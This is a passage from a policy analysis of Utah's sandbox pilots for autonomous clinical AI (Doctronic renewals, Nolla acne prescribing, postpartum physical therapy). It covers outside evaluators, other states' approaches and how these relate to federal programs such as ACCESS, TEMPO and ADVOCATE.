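Doctronic's spring agreement rate of 97% would have failed the first of these tests, even though it was calculated generously. The comparison is rough because the two companies renew different drugs and the state may calculate their rates differently. Still, it is hard to see why a service that renews blood thinners should face a looser standard than one that renews antidepressants.

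Even Legion's standard leaves considerable uncertainty. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 250 decisions (1.6%), the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 4%.

August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. Its software can only renew what a physician has already ordered, and it may send orders directly to pharmacists once it has met the benchmarks in its agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the formularies of the three renewal pilots range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs.

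### Why a first prescription is a larger step

For a renewal, the AI only has to judge whether anything has changed since a clinician chose the drug, and the patient has usually taken it long enough for early side effects to appear. Before a first prescription, the AI must diagnose the problem, judge how serious it is, and decide whether to treat it and with what, without a pill bottle or dispensing record to check its conclusion against.

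Suppose a 34-year-old woman has small red bumps around her mouth. They may be acne, but they could also be rosacea or perioral dermatitis, a rash that steroid creams often provoke. Tretinoin, a standard acne treatment, can irritate both rosacea and perioral dermatitis. Or she may have acne along with irregular periods and new facial hair, which together suggest polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. An AI that asked only about her skin could choose a reasonable cream and miss the underlying condition.

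A wrong diagnosis could also lead renewal software to keep renewing a drug that the patient never needed, because the software largely relies on the original diagnosis without rechecking it.

Utah has reduced the danger by starting with acne. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, and those with organ impairment. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, while a poor choice of cream usually causes sore skin and wastes a few months. So although Nolla's AI makes harder judgments than Doctronic's, its mistakes should do less harm.

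The severity limit is looser than the state's term "low-acuity acne" suggests. The AI must exclude patients who score above 3.5 on a scale that doctors normally use in whole numbers from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe), so moderate acne, which scores 3, qualifies. Doctors often add an oral antibiotic for moderate acne, which the AI cannot prescribe, so it needs to identify patients for whom a cream will not be enough.

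### How Nolla's pilot can advance

At first, two Utah physicians must independently approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to switch to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of its mandatory exclusions "across hundreds of cases." In the final stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported injury or disagreement.

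The 95% threshold may be about as strict in practice as Legion's 98%, though it looks lenient given that diagnosis is harder. If each of two physicians approved 97.5% of prescriptions and their objections were unrelated, both would approve only about 95%. The office does not explain in its FAQ whether both must agree for a case to count.

The rule on missed exclusions is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the AI handles 300 patients, 30 of whom have a condition that should stop it. Even if it catches all 30, its true miss rate could be about 10%, because only those 30 cases test the safeguard. The evaluators could learn more, and sooner, by testing the AI on a few hundred invented patients who are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible.

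Bruce reported that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* said the AI was already prescribing for some patients.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), corrects several weaknesses in Doctronic's. The 12-month test starts when the service opens to customers rather than at signing, so a delayed launch does not shorten it. Nolla must also show the office its customer terms before launch, and those terms cannot limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The liability clause does not mention arbitration, so Nolla might still be able to keep patients' claims out of court.

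Under the office's current rules, companies must report a severe injury or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. These rules are much stronger than Doctronic's original reporting duty.

### Physical therapy after childbirth

Expect Fitness's AI-enabled platform screens women for symptoms after childbirth, assesses them and plans exercises for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and womb. It involves no drugs, which removes one source of harm, but the software still has to determine who should exercise and how.

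Weak pelvic floor muscles can cause leaking urine, and strengthening exercises often help. Some women instead have muscles that are too tense, and the same exercises can make their pain worse. A physical therapist can usually tell the difference with a hands-on examination, which an app cannot perform. The symptom screening also needs to catch emergencies, such as a painful, swollen calf a few weeks after a birth, which may be a blood clot and needs hospital care before any exercise plan.

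The state describes its review stages mostly in terms of physicians and prescriptions. That fits this pilot poorly, because a pelvic floor therapist would judge an exercise plan better than most physicians would.

### The outside evaluators and the two health systems

The state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots on October 5 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that technical auditing firms and academic health organizations will review the AI's decision logs and stress-test its safeguards. The office says they will also vet new proposals "moving forward," so they probably did not vet the October pilots.

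Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain Health, Utah's largest hospital system, and University of Utah Health, its main academic medical center, have both signed on to the state's program. Their exact duties are less clear. University of Utah Health fits the description of an academic evaluator, but the office's FAQ names neither system. Their roles matter because a hospital that uses a tool, or hopes to, would be less independent in evaluating it.

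People from both systems already hold eight of the 21 places listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*, which reviews proposals and suggests safeguards. Michelle Mello, one of the Doctronic pilot's critics, is also a member. The network only advises, and the office makes every decision. If Intermountain or the university also audits the pilots, some of its staff may have helped design the safeguards that their colleagues are checking.

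The state needs outside clinicians' help because it has so many applications. A proposal is 20 to 50 pages long, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page, so the roughly 40 that the state was assessing would total 800 to 2,000 pages. The clinicians review proposals unpaid, usually within about a week, and remain anonymous unless they ask to be named. In that time they can spot an unsuitable drug, but they can hardly test the software.

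In Boyd's slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked members to consider four ways to regulate clinical AI permanently. Three were physician supervision, structured trials, and monitoring for as long as the AI is in use. The fourth would treat AI much like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle discipline. This option closely resembles the license Bressman proposed.

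### Whether this answers the complaints

The medical board had complained that nobody consulted it, and the state has largely addressed this. The board's AI working group now meets regularly with the office, which presents proposals to the group before approval. But the office has not promised to publish the group's advice, so patients cannot tell whether the board's doctors supported Nolla's pilot or objected and were overruled.

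The state has made less progress on independent review. Outside evaluators are a clear improvement on physicians who work for the company, but the office chooses the evaluators and has not committed to publishing their reports. The office also has a stake in the result, since a bad one would reflect poorly on its decision to approve the pilot.

The evaluators may also lack the facts they most need, because Nolla's agreement requires the company to remove identifying details before sharing individual patients' data for outside validation. This protects privacy, but evaluators cannot look up a patient's medical record or find out what happened to them later. The state could solve this by having a trusted body link the logs to medical records before removing the identifying details.

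### Other states

Under existing law in most states, a company that let its AI prescribe without a physician's approval would risk prosecution for unlicensed practice. Those states would therefore need a new law or a sandbox to allow Doctronic's later phases.

Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware as states that have created sandbox frameworks. Texas's program took effect in January 2026 and lets companies test AI for up to 36 months, the same as Utah's maximum if the state grants both extensions. Manatt describes the Texas program as offering legal protection and limited market access. Delaware's plan began with a 2025 resolution directing a state commission to design a sandbox for AI agents. A general AI sandbox is only a starting point, because medical licensing officials would still have to agree to relax their rules.

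In January, BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions* reported that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming were exploring similar approaches. None of the three appears to have announced an agreement with Doctronic by early December. In July, PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* (2026) described a more ambitious approach, licensing AI doctors. A license would give a company a lasting right to operate, unlike a sandbox agreement, which expires and which the state can cancel at any time.

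Other states have restricted AI in health care, though the clearest examples concern therapy and professional titles rather than prescribing. Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025, and Nevada passed a similar restriction on mental and behavioral health care that year. Oregon's law protects nursing titles. An AI that renews blood pressure prescriptions would not in itself violate any of these laws, but each state's ordinary rules on who may prescribe would still apply.

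State medical boards may soon take a more uniform position. In June, their national federation still had no guidance on AI acting alone. In December, it called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation's recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them, and even if Utah's board did, the state could still approve a pilot over the board's objections.

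## How far the state and federal moves form one policy

Between December 1, 2025 and January 13, 2026, Medicare announced ACCESS, the FDA opened TEMPO and relaxed two of its policies in January guidance, Utah made the Doctronic pilot public, and ARPA-H asked for proposals for ADVOCATE. The documents show less coordination than the timing suggests. The FDA and Medicare designed TEMPO and ACCESS to work together. The January guidance and ADVOCATE have similar aims but don't depend on either program, and Utah appears to have acted on its own.

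### What the White House asked for

The administration set out its general aim in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan described health care as especially slow to adopt AI and attributed this to distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It called for a "try-first" culture and recommended regulatory sandboxes around the country where companies and researchers could quickly test AI tools.

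Utah's pilot resembles this proposal, but the White House wanted federal regulators such as the FDA to enable the sandboxes, and the FDA has no formal role in Utah's. The White House also wanted participants to share their data and results openly, but the number of renewal requests in Utah became public only through journalists.

TEMPO is the closest the FDA has come to such a sandbox, though the agency runs it without the states. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the telehealth group ATA Action was still asking the FDA for federal-state sandboxes fifteen months after the plan appeared.

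President Trump's executive order of December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), does not mention health care. It gave the Attorney General until January 10 to set up a task force to challenge restrictive state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department until March 11 to publish a review of them. States with laws that Commerce considers onerous could lose some federal broadband money. Every agency also had to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its own grants.

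The executive order cannot repeal state law, so it did not change who may prescribe. It is more likely to affect clinical AI by putting pressure on individual states. For example, the Commerce Department could list Illinois's ban on AI therapy as onerous. The order also permits, but does not require, the department to name Utah's sandbox as a law that promotes innovation.

Utah's approach fits the order only partly. Trump wants one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of 50 state ones. Utah's pilot lightens the rules, but the state negotiated the terms with one company, and a company expanding across the country might have to negotiate again in each state. The order also called for a bill that would override conflicting state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Medical licensing is not on that list, although the order leaves room for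 more exceptions. Such a bill may not affect general licensing laws anyway, because they are not written about AI, but it could override a law like Illinois's, which is.

### The health department's strategy and its request for ideas

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the three federal agencies, released its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* on December 4. Most of the strategy concerns the department's internal work. HHS had 271 AI projects active or planned in the 2024 fiscal year.

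In its strategy, HHS admitted that its divisions had duplicated work and shared too little. It promised a "OneHHS" approach, with a defined role for each division and a common message to outsiders. It suggested heart disease and diabetes as priorities, and said it was funding technology-enabled care to improve health and control costs. The strategy doesn't mention ACCESS or ADVOCATE, though both fit that description.

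The HHS strategy is more cautious than some of the programs about letting software act alone. HHS wrote that AI "will augment clinicians" and support human decisions. In July, the White House had also promised that AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it. But ARPA-H told ADVOCATE's applicants that it preferred more automation. These documents do not set out a department-wide policy on how much AI may do alone.

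The closest document to a joint plan is the request for comments that HHS published in the Federal Register (2025) on December 23. In it, HHS proposed to use regulation, payment and research together and to "align federal incentives." It also criticized fee-for-service payment as slow to cover new technology and vulnerable to fraud, and this criticism is much of the reasoning behind ACCESS.

However, the request cannot have been the source of the programs, because all four federal moves were public by the time comments closed on February 23, 2026. *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care*, a post by the department's health technology office (ASTP/ONC), asks what it would look like "if we put the whole of HHS" behind the effort, which suggests the department had not yet done so.

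HHS asked ten questions and received 7,330 comments. The questions covered private accreditation and credentialing, and liability for AI that is not a medical device, but none mentioned state medical boards or sandboxes. Utah's pilot was already running by then, so the omission is notable if the department saw the pilot as part of its plan.

### What connects ACCESS and TEMPO

ACCESS and TEMPO are the clearest example of coordination. The FDA announced TEMPO as a collaboration with Medicare's Innovation Center and limited the pilot's relief to devices used in ACCESS care. CMS allowed for these devices in its rules. Mondaq reported that the data manufacturers collect will also support the two agencies' wider work on chronic disease.

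Officials describe ACCESS and TEMPO as a pair. When Dexcom joined TEMPO in July 2026, Abe Sutton, the Innovation Center's director, said in the FDA's announcement that ACCESS provides "a clear payment pathway" while TEMPO helps generate evidence about new technologies. Three of the four known TEMPO participants, Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, were also already on CMS's April list of organizations accepted for ACCESS.

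Even this cooperation had gaps. At the launch, FDA Law Blog said it was unclear whether a company had to apply to both agencies or only one. Morgan Lewis welcomed the joint effort but expected TEMPO to have little effect on the FDA's side. That prediction has held up so far, with four known participants for about 40 places.

The January guidance is more loosely connected to ACCESS, since a company can rely on it without dealing with Medicare. ADVOCATE is tied to the FDA, which is helping ARPA-H work out what evidence the program's software needs. ADVOCATE may also become linked to Medicare, because ACCESS will cover heart failure from April 2027, well before the FDA is likely to authorize an ADVOCATE agent. The agencies may have planned this, or CMS may simply have added another common and expensive disease.

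### Utah's separate route

Utah's sandbox law took effect in May 2024, under President Biden, and the state announced its first agreement before Trump returned to office. Utah signed the Doctronic contract in October 2025, more than a month before Medicare announced ACCESS. No federal agency is a party to the contract. After the launch, Doctronic said it had not communicated with the FDA, according to Penn LDI.

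Utah and the FDA made their announcements on the same day, January 6, but this is weak evidence of a joint plan. Makary presented the FDA's changes at the CES trade show, and Doctronic had already been renewing prescriptions for weeks. If they had been working together, the FDA's guidance would presumably have helped Doctronic, but the FDA continued to treat software that advises patients directly as a device.

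The FDA has helped Utah mainly by leaving the pilot alone, which could reflect either a deliberate federal choice or indecision.

States may end up coordinating through a private group, the Cicero Institute, founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Perrone reported that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on the institute's template. If several of these bills pass, those states would have a common policy that no federal agency wrote. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, told Perrone that economic interests and worries about jobs drive much of the opposition. Those motives probably exist, but they do not explain the objection to flecainide, which Utah accepted by removing the drug.

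### The five moves compared

| Move | Who acts | Barrier lowered | What the AI may do alone | Evidence required | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic pilot | Utah's Office of AI Policy and licensing division | State licensing and telehealth rules | At first, no renewals without a physician's approval; later, renew listed drugs | How often physicians agree with the AI | The office or Doctronic, at any time; the FDA, if the software is a device |
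| ACCESS | CMS | Medicare's reliance on fees for each service | Whatever state law and the FDA already allow | Patients' results, which determine payment | CMS, which can remove a company |
| TEMPO | FDA | Premarket authorization and some research rules | What the FDA accepts for each device, under a clinician's supervision | Early safety data and a reasonable chance of benefit, then results from patients | The FDA, by withdrawing its relief |
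| January guidance | FDA | Device rules for some decision support software and wellness products | Advise a professional or show wellness readings, but not treat | Mostly the maker's own validation, which the FDA does not routinely review | The FDA, by changing its policy |
| ADVOCATE | ARPA-H | Cost and risk of developing the software | Nothing in ordinary care yet; the goal is to adjust heart drugs | Comparison with cardiologists, then randomized trials | ARPA-H, by dropping a team; the FDA, by refusing authorization |

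The health secretary oversees all four federal moves but has no power over Utah's agreement, and Utah could cancel the Doctronic pilot without affecting any federal program. Companies can therefore continue in one program after a setback in another. This protects useful experiments from a single hostile official, but it also makes it harder to act on a warning sign in every program at once.

The programs also cannot easily use each other's evidence. Medicare could not use Utah's agreement rates to tell whether patients' blood pressure had fallen, and Utah could not use ACCESS's blood pressure readings to tell whether the software had missed a dangerous drug interaction. The programs would fit together better if they all reported serious harm in the same way.

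### One patient and five programs

Suppose a 68-year-old woman in Provo has high blood pressure and Original Medicare. She takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day and has no refills left. She also wears a wristband that estimates her blood pressure.

She goes to Doctronic's website, confirms that she is in Utah, and submits a selfie and photo ID, as Axios described. The chatbot interviews her, and a physician approves the renewal. She pays the $4 charge herself, but her Medicare drug plan may pay for the tablets. The pharmacy's claim must identify an individual prescriber, and the physician named on the order meets that requirement. A federal program could therefore pay for drugs renewed through Utah's pilot without having made any decision about AI prescribing.

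Suppose her wristband has been showing blood pressure readings of about 150 over 90. Under the FDA's wellness policy, it may display those numbers and suggest a medical evaluation, but its maker may not offer them as a guide to treatment. She could mention the readings when the chatbot asks whether her drug is working, and the AI should then pass her case to a physician. Doctronic's contract does not describe any direct connection to a wearable. If the company built such a connection and used the readings to decide on renewals, the wellness policy would not cover that medical use. An FDA-cleared blood pressure cuff would avoid this problem.

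Her high blood pressure qualifies her for ACCESS's early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, the only one for which CMS accepted Doctronic. She could use Doctronic for both programs unless CMS randomly assigned her to the control group, in which case she could keep buying $4 renewals but could not join the track for a year.

The $4 renewal would not qualify for ACCESS by itself, because Medicare uses ACCESS to pay for a year of monitored care. Renewing a patient's lisinopril could be part of that care. If it were, Doctronic would struggle to justify charging the patient another $4, because companies in Medicare agree to accept Medicare's approved amount as full payment for covered services.

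The company would earn up to $360 for her first year in ACCESS, compared with $16 a year from four renewals. But to count as a success, she would have to lower her systolic pressure from 150 to 135 or less and also meet the weight target. If she needs a higher dose to do that, a licensed prescriber has to order it, because Utah only lets the AI continue her current dose.

State licensing could also become a problem, because CMS requires ACCESS companies to comply with it. The agency's FAQ makes an exception for the FDA's enforcement discretion but none for a state's promise not to enforce its rules, which is most of what Utah gave Doctronic. The missing exception matters little while a physician approves every order. If Doctronic wanted its AI to send orders alone for ACCESS patients, CMS would have to decide whether Utah's promise counts as compliance.

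To join ACCESS, Doctronic would also have to settle whether medical device rules apply to its renewals, a question it has so far avoided in Utah. CMS makes each company responsible for ensuring that any medical device it uses is either legally on the market for that purpose or covered by the FDA's enforcement discretion. TEMPO could provide that discretion. As long as physicians approve its renewals, Doctronic has a plausible case for admission, at least for blood pressure drugs, because the FDA admitted Cadence's program for starting and adjusting them. But Doctronic would have to request relief from rules that it says do not apply to its renewals. The FDA has not named Doctronic as a participant.

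Even if the FDA admitted Doctronic to TEMPO, TEMPO would not cover the $4 service as Utah residents now use it. The woman in Provo would be covered only as an ACCESS patient, and a privately insured neighbor who pays $4 for the same renewal would not be covered. It would also be hard to keep the software in TEMPO once physicians stopped approving orders in advance, because TEMPO is for clinician-supervised care.

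ADVOCATE comes closest to the help she may need, because its agent is supposed to adjust blood pressure drugs as well as renew them. But the program focuses on heart failure, its large trials run until about the end of 2029, and none of the hospital systems named for those trials is in Utah. If the FDA later authorized an agent for patients like her, her doctor could prescribe it and ACCESS might pay for the care. Utah would still have to decide whether the agent could raise her dose without a licensed prescriber's approval, because the Doctronic agreement covers only renewals by that company.
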